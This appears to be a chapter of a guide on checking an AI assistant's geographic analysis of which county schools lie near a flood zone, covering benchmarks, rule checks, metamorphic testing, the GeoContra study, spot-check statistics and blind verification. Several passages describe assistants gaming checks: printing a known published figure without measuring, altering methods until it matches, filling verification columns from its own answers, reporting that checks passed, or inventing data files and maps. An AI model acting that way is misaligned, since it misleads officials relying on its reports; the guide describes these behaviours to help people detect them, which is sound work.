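These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 70 street-level questions about West Lafayette, Indiana. A coordinate counted as correct if it was within 50 metres of the known location, and a route length if it was within 1% of the known length. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest among models from different companies, at 12.0%. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, scored 3.1%, and letting it reason for longer raised its score only to 4.3%.

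With access to a map database and routing software, GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3%, and the models from different companies scored between 92% and 100%. Choudhary and colleagues took the correct answers from the same map data and software that the models could use, so these scores show that the models called the tools properly, but not that the map was right. The test also covered only West Lafayette, a small city where the models generally made larger errors in a preliminary test than they did in Chicago or New York.

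The county should treat any coordinate without a source as recalled by the model, and replace it with the one in the official school register. To measure how far off the recalled coordinates are, the official can calculate their RMSE against the register for a sample of 30 schools. The sample should include small schools on the edge of the county, because the model's coordinates are more likely to be accurate for famous schools in the centre.

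### How known values mislead

The two numbers may measure different things. Official statistics often give a county's land area and total area separately, and on a coast the boundary can run far out to sea. If the script measures the whole polygon, including 300 square kilometres of water, and the official compares the result with the land area of 1,500 square kilometres, the ratio is 1.2 even though the calculation is correct. When a ratio matches no known mistake, it is worth checking how the published figure is defined before concluding that the script is wrong.

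Differences in date also make counts hard to compare. A register from last year may list 397 schools when the file has 400, and only checking the names will show whether the three extra entries are new schools or duplicates.

A generalised boundary, simplified so that it draws faster, can be more misleading. Simplification cuts off some bends and fills in others, so the area may stay within 1% of the official figure while the line is 200 metres out in places. A flood zone with such an outline would pass the area check but be too inaccurate for applying a 100-metre rule.

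The assistant may also already have the published value. It could print 1,500 without measuring anything, or keep changing its method until it gets 1,500. Possible remedies are to choose an obscure quantity or to alter a copy of the data. If the official deletes ten schools, the count should fall to 390, and if a colleague cuts a township of 100 square kilometres out of the boundary, the area should fall to 1,400. If the assistant still answers 400 and 1,500, it isn't using the altered copy.

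*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) applied a similar idea to eleven models that answered questions from a written brief about a local area. The researchers planted one false premise in each case and labelled every claim by source and correctness. This separated the models that had used the brief from those that had answered from memory and happened to be right. The result of the false-premise test sometimes changed between identical runs, so the official should try the altered file more than once.

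Finally, two mistakes can cancel each other out. Suppose an assistant measures a distance of 10 kilometres in London using Web Mercator and gets 16.1. It then converts this to miles, getting 10.0, but labels the result "kilometres". The answer is right, but the same script in Madrid, at 40.4° north, would turn 10 kilometres into 8.2. In the county, a join that loses four schools and counts four others twice still returns 62 rows. Checking a second known value that the suspected mistakes would affect differently will usually reveal the error. This could be a known length at another latitude for the distance, or the number of different school names in the table for the join.

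## Rules that any correct result must satisfy

A rule check tests whether a result has a property that every correct result must have. The official can use one to check the list of schools at risk without having a correct list to compare it with. For example, the analysis must account for each of the 400 schools exactly once, and no school can be a negative distance from the flood zone.

### Rules for a single output

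The simplest rules need nothing but the output file.

| Rule | An error that breaks it | An error that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 400 schools go in and 400 rows come out | A join drops the schools that match nothing | A join drops four schools and repeats four others |
| Each school identifier appears once | A school near two flood polygons gets two rows | The assistant gives one school's result to another |
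| No distance is negative | The script reads a NoData value of −9999 as a distance | The distances are in feet instead of metres |
| Every share lies between 0 and 1 | The assistant divides by the wrong township's total and gets 1.3 | The same mistake gives 0.3 |
| Parts add up to the whole | A school on a boundary counts in two townships | A school counts in the wrong township |
| Every school lies inside the county's extent | The script swaps latitude and longitude | A school is 2 kilometres from its true position |

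The first two rules work best as a pair, because each misses errors that the other catches.

Limits such as "between 0 and 1" catch a mistake only when it is large enough to push the result outside them. Suppose the assistant also reports the share of each township that lies in the flood zone, but counts some land twice by adding up the areas of overlapping flood polygons. In a township of 100 square kilometres with 90 in the zone, an overlap of 22 gives a share of 1.12, which is impossible. In another township of the same size, with 60 square kilometres in the zone and an overlap of 15, the share is 0.75 instead of 0.60, which is wrong but still within the limits.

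The rule about parts and wholes can catch the second case if the script measures the dry land separately, by cutting the flood zone out of the township. It then finds 40 square kilometres of dry land, and 75 + 40 makes 115 instead of 100. If the script instead calculates the dry land as 100 − 75, the parts will always add up and the check can't catch the error.

Every school must fall within the county's extent, the rectangle between the county's lowest and highest coordinates. For a county at 74° west, swapping latitude and longitude moves every school to Antarctica. If the file stores blank coordinates as zeros, the schools with blank coordinates end up in the sea off West Africa. The rule should apply only to the schools, since flood polygons often continue into the next county.

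### Rules that compare two runs

Other rules specify how the result should change when the input changes. Checking a program against such rules is called metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). Testers usually ignore a test once the program passes it, but this method uses it to build a new one and checks whether the two outputs fit the rule. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives a simple example: a number and its negative must have the same square, so a tester can check a squaring function without knowing any squares.

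*How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?* (Poon, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) describes a case closer to the county's. A supermarket has a spreadsheet of 5,000 items and wants to know how many of its fast-moving items make no profit. Somebody writing the formula types "S" for slow-moving instead of "F" for fast-moving, and "equal to zero" instead of "zero or less". The formula returns a number, but there are too many rows to check it by hand. A manager could instead lower the price of one profitable, fast-moving item to below its cost and recheck the number. It should rise by one, but with the faulty formula it stays the same.

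The county has at least four rules of this type.

Widening the buffer from 100 to 200 metres can't remove a school from the list of schools inside it. Comparing names is a better check than comparing totals, because the total still rises if a run drops three schools and adds five.

A buffer of 100 kilometres must include all 400 schools, since the county measures only 40 kilometres from south to north. If the assistant forgot the buffer and tested only for schools inside the zone, the list would be the same at 100 metres, 200 metres and 100 kilometres, which would satisfy the first rule but break the second. A school without coordinates would also be missing from the 100-kilometre list.

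Splitting the schools into a northern and a southern half and counting each separately must not change the total. An assistant that reads only the first 50 rows of its own result might report 50 schools for the whole county, but 28 and 34 for the halves, which add up to 62. The analysis of each half needs to include the whole flood zone. If the assistant also splits the zone, it can miss a school just north of the dividing line that was listed because of a polygon to the south. The test would then produce different totals even if the original analysis was right.

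Moving both the schools and the flood zone 5 kilometres east must leave the list unchanged. If the assistant typed in the schools' coordinates from memory, only the flood zone will move, and the list will change. Rotating the two layers together must not change the list either. Doubling the size of both layers doubles every distance, so the buffer must also double, from 100 to 200 metres, to produce the same list.

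### Faults in spatial databases

*Finding Logic Bugs in Spatial Database Engines via Affine Equivalent Inputs* (Deng, Mang and colleagues, 2024) uses rules like the last one to test databases that store and query shapes. Its program, Spatter, generates shapes, then shifts, turns, stretches or slants all of them in the same way. These changes cannot affect whether one shape covers, crosses or touches another. Spatter runs the same query before and after and compares the number of matches. If the numbers differ, at least one is wrong.

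In one test, a line from (0, 1) to (2, 0) passed through (0.2, 0.9), but PostGIS, a widely used spatial database, reported that the line did not cover that point. PostGIS gave the right answer after a transformation put one end of the line at (0, 0). It moves shapes to the origin before comparing them, and it lost some precision in this move. The transformed line already had an end at the origin, so the error did not occur.

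Over four months, Deng and colleagues found 34 previously unknown bugs. Developers confirmed 30, of which ten caused crashes and 20 gave wrong answers without an error message. The other methods the researchers considered would have missed 14 of those 20. One of these methods is running the same query in two databases, but PostGIS and DuckDB Spatial both depend on the GEOS library, so they can make the same mistake. *Metamorphic testing of mapping software* reports several real bugs in Google Maps, also found by comparing runs.

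GeoPandas also uses GEOS, so these bugs could in principle affect the county's analysis. However, 13 of the 20 wrong answers involved collections that mixed points, lines and polygons, and six involved empty shapes. The county's files of school points and flood polygons should contain few of either, so a mistake in the assistant's script is much more likely than a mistake in the library.

### False alarms and missed errors

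A broken rule proves that a result is wrong only if every correct result obeys the rule. Testers call such a rule sound. "A wider buffer must catch more schools" is not sound, because widening a buffer from 100 to 200 metres may add no schools. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) gives the rule that, in a network without directions, the shortest path from A to B is as long as the shortest path from B to A. A correct program could break the same rule on a road map with one-way streets.

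Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested sound and unsound rules on a related problem, in which a language model turns a description such as "deliver these goods as cheaply as possible" into equations for a solver. One of their sound rules is that a larger budget can't make the best plan worse. Their rules raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An earlier method used an unsound rule, which required the result to change by at least 5% when a number in the problem became extreme, and it flagged 54.9% of the same models.

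The sound rules still caught only 56.1% of the main types of error that had been planted. Li and Hai also proved that this kind of test can't detect some errors. If a model always gets one number wrong by the same factor, changing only that number won't reveal the error. The county's Web Mercator error is an example. It shortens every buffer by the same factor, so a wider buffer still includes every school that a narrower one does. Repeating the analysis with both layers in another local grid could reveal the error, but only if the script measures in the grid it receives.

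Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. In their experiments, a few varied two-run rules found almost as many faults as comparison with correct answers did. They also cite earlier studies in which two-run rules consistently found more faults than single-run rules. But they tested five small Java programs, with one planted fault at a time and carefully written specifications. A request about "schools" and "the flood zone" is much more ambiguous, and a rule can't catch a misunderstanding shared by the person who wrote it. The more useful lesson for the county is to vary the rules, for example by splitting the schools as well as changing the buffer distance, because buffers of 150, 200 and 250 metres test nearly the same thing.

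An assistant can also suggest rules. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had language models write rules and test inputs for ten programs, including databases. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, so models can write rules that find real faults. But a survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), warns that models also write plausible but logically invalid rules, and recommends that experts review them. One way to review a rule is to look for a correct result that would break it.

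Rules work better on a table than on a chat reply, because it is much easier to tell whether two columns of school identifiers are the same than whether two pieces of text are. Terragni reports on about 560,000 tests of how three language models handled text, with rules such as "a paraphrased question must get the same answer". The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real errors. In the others, for example, the paraphrase might have changed the meaning, or both answers might have been acceptable.

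### GeoContra, step by step

Xiao and colleagues built rules like these into GeoContra, which returns a model's script for repair if the script breaks any of them.

It starts from a contract, a file that states the request in a form a program can check. The contract lists the input files, with their columns, row counts and coordinate systems. It also lists the columns the output should have and the rules for the task. For a task like the county's, the rules would include a projected coordinate system and one output row per school. The contract also names the operations the script should use and the shortcuts it must avoid. In a task about walking times, for example, the script must follow the paths and may not use straight-line distance.

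The first check is done without running the code. It looks for any buffer, distance or area calculated before the script handles the coordinate system, for references to columns that don't exist, for the forbidden shortcuts, and for reversed spatial predicates, such as asking which points contain a polygon.

GeoContra then runs the script and inspects the output file, which must exist, open and have the right columns and number of rows. It also checks most of the single-output rules above: no duplicate identifiers, no negative counts, distances or times, and no shares outside 0 to 1.

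A third check is whether the script used the operation that the task requires. A script that counts features within a distance has to create a buffer and then add up the matches for each original feature. Otherwise, it could write a neat table without doing the analysis.

If any check fails, GeoContra sends the script back to the model with a description of each violation, the line where it occurred and a suggested fix. The model writes a new version, which goes through all the checks again. This repeats until no violations remain or the model reaches a fixed limit on attempts. The two main models averaged about one repair for every two tasks.

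Xiao and colleagues created 7,079 tasks from OpenStreetMap data for 15 areas in and around Boston. About 42% involved counting the features within a given distance of other features, which closely resembles the county's question. Each model attempted every task twice, once alone and once with GeoContra.

| Model | Set-up | Script ran | Ran and broke no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Alone | 90.9% | 47.6% |
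| DeepSeek-V4 | With GeoContra | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Alone | 94.7% | 57.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | With GeoContra | 97.6% | 81.5% |

With GeoContra, the share of DeepSeek's scripts that ran to the end but broke at least one rule fell from 43.3% to 20.7%. Eleven open models, which attempted 300 tasks each, improved from 18.3% to 44.9% on average. Tasks about faulty shapes were the main group on which the two main models did not improve.

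One of DeepSeek's scripts, which calculated walking times to hospitals in Watertown, ran without errors but produced some negative times, which the check of the output file caught. Given the contract, DeepSeek wrote a script that passed on the first attempt. The Somerville script never tested whether walking paths crossed the zones around water. It produced no impossible numbers, but the check for required operations caught the omission because the script contained no spatial join or similar test. Kimi added one after one round of feedback.

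### What "correct" means in these results

Xiao and colleagues call the table's last column "spatial correctness", but without reference answers like those of Pothuri and colleagues, we can't tell how many of the 77.5% were right.

The comparison also favours GeoContra. Both set-ups gave the model the question, the files and the list of output columns, but only GeoContra's prompt included the rules, the expected operations, the forbidden shortcuts and an instruction to keep features that had no matches. Without that instruction, a model might leave out a park with no bus stop nearby, which is reasonable for some questions, but the check would count the missing row as an error. The gain of 29.9 percentage points therefore combines the effects of stating the rules and repairing the script, which the paper doesn't separate.

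The same rules guided the repairs and determined the score, so a model that can revise its script until the checks pass will score well even if it has fixed nothing else.

The code check looks for familiar ways of handling coordinate systems, so it could also reject a correct script that uses an unusual one.

The results are still good evidence that models often break basic geographic rules and can fix many violations once someone points them out. The Watertown case also suggests putting the rules in the request, which takes little effort. The official could ask for all 400 schools, including those not at risk, with straight-line distances in metres on a local grid.

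### A wrong count that breaks no rule

American flood maps divide the high-risk area into several zones. Engineers have calculated how high the water would rise in zone AE but not in zone A. Both belong to the flood zone that the official means. If 15 of the 62 schools at risk are near zone A alone, and the assistant keeps only the polygons with the code AE, it will report 47 schools instead of 62.

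| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Rows and identifiers | 400 rows with 400 different identifiers |
| Distances | None below zero |
| Parts and whole | 33 inside, 14 outside but within 100 metres, 353 further away: 400 in total |
| Extent | All schools inside the county's rectangle |
| Buffer of 200 metres | 61 schools, including all 47 |
| Buffer of 100 kilometres | All 400 schools |
| Northern and southern halves | 21 + 26 = 47 |
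| Both layers moved 5 kilometres east | The same 47 schools |

The script also uses a local grid, real column names, a buffer and a join, so it would pass the kinds of checks that GeoContra makes. The county's area would also match the official figure. These rules can't detect that some flood zone polygons are missing, because none of them specifies which polygons belong to the zone.

Now that we know about this mistake, we can add a rule that requires the assistant to list every zone code in the flood file, with how many polygons it used and how many it left out for each. These counts will add up to the total number of polygons even in the wrong analysis, but the official will see that the assistant left out all of zone A.

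### Rules to ask for

Poon and colleagues recommend two-run rules for people with no training in software, who often know the subject well enough to say how a result should change. The official can ask the assistant to run the rules, but should check in the output file that they hold instead of relying on a message that all checks passed.

The file should be a spreadsheet with a row for every school and columns for the identifier, coordinates, township, distance to the flood zone, and a yes or no for the 100-metre rule. Three more yes-or-no columns should come from new runs of the analysis: one with a 200-metre buffer, one with a 100-kilometre buffer, and one with both layers moved 5 kilometres east. If the assistant fills in these three columns from the distance column, they will match the distances even when the distances are wrong.

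The official can then check the following with the spreadsheet's sort and filter buttons:

1. There are 400 rows. Removing duplicate identifiers from a copy of the sheet removes nothing.
2. After sorting by distance, there are no negative numbers or blanks.
3. Every school with a "yes" at 100 metres has a distance of 100 or less, and every school with a "no" has a larger one. A difference of a few centimetres doesn't matter.
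4. No school has a "yes" at 100 metres and a "no" at 200.
5. All 400 schools have a "yes" at 100 kilometres.
6. The "yes" column for the moved layers is the same as the original one.
7. The township totals in the assistant's summary match the rows in the file and add up to the county total.
8. The lowest and highest latitude and longitude lie inside the county's extent.
9. On a second sheet, the flood polygons that the assistant used and those it left out add up to the number in the flood file, and the official agrees with every zone code left out.

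## Spot checks: which results to check, and how many

The assistant that left zone A out of the flood zone broke none of the rules, but an official could find the mistake by checking a single school. The official looks up a school near zone A on the original flood map and sees that it is at risk, while the assistant's table has it marked "no". Checking selected results to judge the rest is called a spot check. How much it reveals depends on how the official selects the schools. If 15 of the 400 schools were wrongly left out, a random selection of 60 would include at least one of them 92% of the time, and a random selection of 30 would do so 70% of the time.

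### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the official checks 60 schools chosen at random and the assistant is right about all of them. The error rate could still be almost 5%. The calculation takes two lines:

- If a share p of the schools is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ.
- That chance is 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

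With 60 checks, 3/n is 5%. If 5% of the schools were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about one time in twenty, and a higher error rate would make that even less likely. So after 60 checks with no errors, statisticians say the error rate is below 5% "at 95% confidence". For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 7.7%.

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. The same question applies to the schools, because someone who only confirms that each school exists will find no wrong distances, however many schools they check.

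The length of the list has little effect on the precision of a spot check unless the sample is a large part of the list. Sixty clean checks from a list of 40,000 schools would also be consistent with an error rate of 5%. In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) call it a common misconception that precision depends on the percentage sampled.

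For a list as short as the county's, a small correction helps. Each check removes a school from the list, so during the draw the list has on average about N − n/2 schools left, where N is its full length:

largest likely number of wrong schools ≈ (3/n) × (N − n/2)

For 60 clean checks out of 400, this gives 0.05 × 370, or about 18 schools instead of 20. The last column below uses the exact calculation.

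| Clean checks | Limit by the rule of three | Wrong schools that could remain among the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 36 |
| 60 | 5% | 18 |
| 100 | 3% | 10 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 4 |

Eighteen schools is a large number compared with the 62 listed as at risk, even though it is a small share of all 400. A random sample of 60 would include only about nine of those 62. If the official mainly wants to know whether the listed schools belong on the list, checking all 62 makes more sense. That check would not find schools that the assistant wrongly left off, because they are among the other 338.

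The rule also helps judge other people's checks. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents collected data from studies of how people work with AI. Another agent rechecked the numbers from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if that agent missed nothing, up to 10% of all the papers could still contain a wrong number.

If the result for one of the 60 schools is wrong, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the limit rises to 8%. But the official should find out why it is wrong before calculating anything, because the same cause has probably affected other schools. After the assistant corrects its script, the official needs a new random sample, since the correction may have fixed only the schools in the old one.

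### Drawing the sample

The official should not ask the assistant to choose the random schools. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to human review. GPT-6 Sol picked close to 1% but chose them by their identifiers. In one batch of 1,008 requests, it picked 17 of the 18 whose identifiers were in the lowest 1% of the possible range, and none of the other 990. The other three models rarely picked any. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost every time.

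The models in these tests decided about one request at a time, so an assistant that picks 60 schools from a list might fail differently. The official can avoid the problem by drawing the sample in a spreadsheet. She adds a column of random numbers, pastes them back as fixed values so that they stop changing, sorts by that column and takes the first 60 schools. The best time to draw the sample is after the assistant has delivered its table, so that the assistant can't take extra care over the sampled schools.

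### Errors that a random sample misses

The limit of 5% says nothing about where the remaining errors are. Take the buffer in Web Mercator, which reaches only 76 metres on the ground instead of 100, and suppose that eight schools lie between 76 and 100 metres from the flood zone. The assistant wrongly leaves out all eight and is right about the other 392. The chance that a random 30 misses every one of them is

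(370/400) × (369/399) × … × (363/393) ≈ 0.53

So more than half the time, the official would find nothing wrong. A random sample of 60 schools would still miss all eight errors 27% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the official would have to check 124 schools.

Random checks work much better when errors are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) considers audits of whether researchers still understand work that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the audits would end in failure, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. In the county's case, the results are wrong for only 2% of the schools, so 17 random checks would be much less likely to find an error.

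However, the official can predict that this kind of error would occur close to the 100-metre line, and check every school in a band around it. The band has to be wide enough to allow for possible errors in the assistant's distances, because the official uses them to select the schools. In Web Mercator, the eight schools appear to be 100 to 132 metres away. A band from 95 to 105 metres would miss most of them, while one from 50 to 150 metres would include all eight and perhaps 12 others. Twenty checks would then find every error, provided the official measures over the curved Earth and not on the assistant's map.

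Errors also concentrate near edges in maps made from satellite images. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global maps of surface water in which half of the check points were in error-prone places, mainly shorelines and river banks. The maps were 98% to 100% accurate over all the points, but 74% to 89% accurate in the error-prone places.

Checks chosen by judgement alone can miss errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs that contained planted errors. When it could look up only one line, it picked one with an error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. The experiment tested one model and no people.

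### A plan with two parts

The county needs both kinds of check. The targeted part looks for errors where they are most likely, and the random part estimates how many remain elsewhere. A plan for the 400 schools might start with these 45 targeted checks:

| Where to look | Schools | An error that this can find |
|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold: the assistant's distance is between 50 and 150 metres | 20 | The buffer is too narrow or too wide |
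| Extreme values: the largest distances | 10 | The assistant placed a school in the wrong town |
| Borders between data sources, such as two flood map files | 10 | The files overlap, leave a gap or use different coordinate systems |
| Empty results: schools near the river in a township with no school at risk | 5 | The flood data for that township is missing |

How many results to check depends on the data. If 70 schools lie within the band around the threshold, the official should try to check all 70, or at least start with those closest to the threshold.

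The random part is a sample of 60 from the other 355 schools. If the sample contains no errors, those 355 schools could still contain up to about 15. The official checked every one of the first 45 schools, so any errors there are already known.

The official should not pool the targeted and random checks to calculate an error rate. If the targeted checks find eight errors in 45 schools and the random ones find none in 60, pooling them gives 8 in 105, or 7.6%, while the actual rate in this example is 2%. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes an audit of 500 records that a program had marked as verified. The researchers examined 22 that looked suspicious and a random 120 of the other 478, and reported the two groups separately because pooling them would have overstated the error rate.

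The random part is worth keeping even though it finds fewer errors per check, because the official can only target mistakes that somebody has thought of. Suppose the assistant used an old flood map for part of the county, and the official believes there is only one map. No targeted group would be chosen to catch this mistake, but a random sample would include the affected schools in proportion to their number.

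### Errors that cluster in space

To save travel time, a checker might visit all the schools in a few neighbourhoods instead of 60 scattered ones. But the checker can learn much less from 60 checks made this way than from 60 scattered checks.

Suppose the 400 schools form 40 neighbourhoods of ten, and the assistant has used the wrong data for two neighbourhoods, so that all 20 schools there are wrong. A random 60 from the whole county misses all 20 only about 4% of the time. A checker who visits every school in six random neighbourhoods also checks 60 schools but misses both bad neighbourhoods 72% of the time:

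(34/40) × (33/39) ≈ 0.72

In this example, the results for a neighbourhood are either all right or all wrong, so once the checker has checked one school there, checking the other nine adds no information. The 60 checks therefore provide only as much information as six, one in each neighbourhood.

Most errors cluster less strongly. A common formula for how many independent checks a clustered sample is worth is

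n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of checks in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the errors within a cluster are, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. With ten schools per neighbourhood and a ρ of 0.2, the 60 checks are worth about 21 independent checks (60 ÷ 2.8). The rule of three then gives a limit of roughly 14% instead of 5%. The official won't know ρ in advance, so it is safest to spread the checks out by choosing schools at random from the whole list.

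If two schools in a random sample happen to be neighbours, neither needs to be replaced. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that clustered errors don't bias the result of a properly random sample, and that moving or discarding points because they are close together can spoil the calculation. Replacing neighbours would give schools in crowded areas a smaller chance of selection.

But a sample that is large enough for the county can be too small for any one part of it. With 60 random checks, a neighbourhood of ten schools gets an average of 1.5 checks, and about one in five such neighbourhoods gets none. If the decision concerns a single town, the official should draw a separate sample from that town.

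### Area estimates from a map with errors

The results so far have been rows in a table, but an assistant can also classify a satellite image taken after a storm, labelling each pixel as flooded or dry. If the flooded area is estimated by counting flooded pixels, dry land labelled as flooded makes the estimate too large, and floodwater labelled as dry makes it too small. The estimate is wrong unless these errors cancel out.

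*Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) explains how to correct the total with a sample. Suppose the image covers 100,000 hectares, of which the assistant maps 10,000 as flooded. The official draws 100 random points from the land mapped as flooded and 100 from the land mapped as dry. A checker then finds out what was there, for example from sharper aerial photographs taken on the same day. The checker finds that 80 of the points mapped as flooded were flooded, and so were five of the points mapped as dry.

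Each set of points represents the land that it came from. The 80% applies to 10,000 hectares and the 5% to 90,000, which gives this confusion matrix, a table that compares the mapped classes with the true ones:

| | Truly flooded | Truly dry | Total mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as flooded | 8,000 ha | 2,000 ha | 10,000 ha |
| Mapped as dry | 4,500 ha | 85,500 ha | 90,000 ha |
| Estimated true total | 12,500 ha | 87,500 ha | 100,000 ha |

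The first column gives the error-adjusted area, 8,000 + 4,500 = 12,500 hectares. That is a quarter more than the assistant mapped.

The map correctly shows 8,000 hectares as flooded and 85,500 as dry, so its overall accuracy is 93.5%. That is only 6 percentage points better than a map that showed the whole area as dry, which would be 87.5% accurate. Two other figures are better measures of how well the map shows the flood. The user's accuracy, which is the share of the land mapped as flooded that really was flooded, is 80%. The producer's accuracy, which is the share of the flooded land that the map shows as flooded, is 8,000 ÷ 12,500, or 64%, so the map misses more than a third of the flood.

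An assistant that does this calculation may fail to weight the points by area. It would then estimate 42,500 hectares of flooding, because 85 of the 200 points, or 42.5%, were flooded. The official can easily spot this mistake by asking for the matrix in hectares and comparing its row totals with the mapped areas.

### The margin of error

The estimate of 12,500 hectares depends on which points the official happened to draw. To calculate the 95% margin of error, the formula of Olofsson and colleagues combines the uncertainty from the two sets of points:

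1.96 × √[10,000² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 99 + 90,000² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 99] ≈ 3,900 hectares

The true area is therefore probably between about 8,600 and 16,400 hectares. This range includes the assistant's 10,000, so the sample isn't strong evidence that the map shows too little flooding overall.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the land mapped as dry, where each flooded point represents 900 hectares. Increasing the sample there from 100 points to 400 would reduce the margin of error to about 2,100 hectares, if 5% of the points were still flooded. Adding 300 points to the land mapped as flooded would hardly change the margin.

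Another option is to sample the edge of the mapped flood separately. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend this for rare types of land, because maps tend to miss them near their mapped boundaries. Suppose that 10,000 hectares of the land mapped as dry lie in a strip along the edge, and that 37% of the strip is flooded but only 1% of the dry-mapped land beyond it. The flooded total is still 12,500 hectares, but with 100 points in each of the three parts the margin would be about 2,000 hectares. Without a separate strip, a similar margin would take roughly 400 points on the land mapped as dry, and 200 more points in total.

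The worked example by Olofsson and colleagues shows how much a few sample points can affect an area estimate. Their invented forest map marks 18,000 hectares as deforested and has an overall accuracy of 95%. A sample of 640 points gives an estimate of 21,158 hectares, plus or minus 6,158. About a quarter of that estimate comes from three points where the map missed deforestation, because each of them represents a very large area. The example can also be used to test an assistant's code, which should return the same estimate and margin from the same counts. Freie Universität Berlin's *Area Adjusted Accuracies* provides a script that reproduces these results.

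The adjusted total doesn't show which hectares are wrong. The county could use it to help estimate the cost of the damage, but not to tell whether a particular school was flooded.

### How to do one check well

All these calculations assume that the checker gets the right answer. A checker who knows what the assistant said may be inclined to agree with it, especially in a close case. If the assistant puts a school 97 metres from the zone, and the school's site extends from 90 to 110 metres away, the checker can easily choose a point that gives 97. For this reason, Tyukavina and colleagues advise that the experts who label the check points should not know the map's labels.

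For one school, a blind check could go like this:

1. The official gives the checker the school's name and identifier, without the assistant's coordinates, distance or yes-or-no answer.
2. Both agree on what to measure, such as the distance from the nearest wall of the main building to the edge of the original flood map, and on the tolerance.
3. The checker finds the building in the school register, on aerial imagery or by visiting it, and measures the distance.
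4. The checker writes down the answer, the source, its date and how certain the answer is.
5. Only then does the official put the assistant's answer beside it.

The checker should use a source that can reveal the possible error. A visit can show that the school moved last year, but it can't show where the official flood line runs, because the line isn't marked on the ground. Imagery shows a building but not always whether it is still a school. If the assistant used the school register, the checker needs imagery or a visit to find mistakes in the register.

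Shuffling the random and targeted schools together also helps, because the checker then can't tell which ones the official suspects. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) used this method to test an AI agent that had searched a large collection of Slovak web pages for faults. A native speaker received 358 documents, including 40 chosen at random for comparison, in shuffled order and with no sign of where each had come from. But the same person judged the candidate problems by adopting a list of proposed verdicts without considering each one independently. A county checker could do the same if given a table that the assistant has already filled in.

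The official should record schools that are hard to judge as unresolved and not replace them with easier ones, because the assistant may have made its mistakes on the difficult cases. In the Slovak study, 103 of the 358 documents never received a label. If four of the county's 60 schools remain unresolved, the official can calculate the error rate twice, once counting them as correct and once as wrong.

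When the checker and the assistant disagree, a second person should measure the school without seeing either answer. This person should also measure some schools on which the two agreed. If only the disagreements are rechecked, correcting the checker's mistakes raises the assistant's score, while any mistakes that both made stay hidden.

Labels made by experts need this second look too. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a study in which experts who labelled land from images disagreed on about 30% of cases. They also give an example of how small errors in the reference labels can distort a check. In it, a type of land covers 20% of an area, and the map finds 90% of it. If the reference labels are 95% accurate, with errors unrelated to the map's, that type of land appears to cover 23% of the area, and the map appears to find only 76% of it.

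More checks of the same quality won't correct this, because the same kind of mistake keeps occurring. In another comparison that Tyukavina and colleagues report, 100 reference points that were 99% accurate gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 that were 95% accurate. For the county, 60 careful measurements are likely to be more useful than a quick look at all 400 schools.

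## Checking maps

Anyone who put a map of the assistant's result beside the official flood map would have noticed that it omitted zone A, because whole stretches of the flood zone would be missing. Other mistakes don't show on a map. If the county fills a sheet 40 centimetres tall, a buffer that reaches 76 metres instead of 100 is only a quarter of a millimetre narrower. Some of the maps that assistants deliver also aren't made from data.

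### Telling a plotted map from a generated picture

The official can find out in four steps whether the assistant plotted its map from data or generated a picture:

1. Ask the assistant for the data file behind the map and the code that drew it. The data should be in a GIS format such as GeoPackage, shapefile or GeoJSON. An ordinary PNG or JPEG is just the picture again.
2. Open the file in other software, such as QGIS, on top of a street map. The dots should fall on school buildings.
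3. Click on a few dots. The software shows the row behind each one, and the official compares the name, identifier and position with the school register.
4. Have a colleague run the code. It should read the data file and draw the same map again.

The third step matters because an assistant that has no data file can still write one from memory when somebody asks for it.

The look of a map is weaker evidence. Garbled letters suggest that an image model made it, but a map with perfect spelling may also be invented. Some image tools add a digital watermark to their output. A watermark is strong evidence that somebody used the tool, but a missing one proves little because not every tool adds it.

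### Three official maps from 2026

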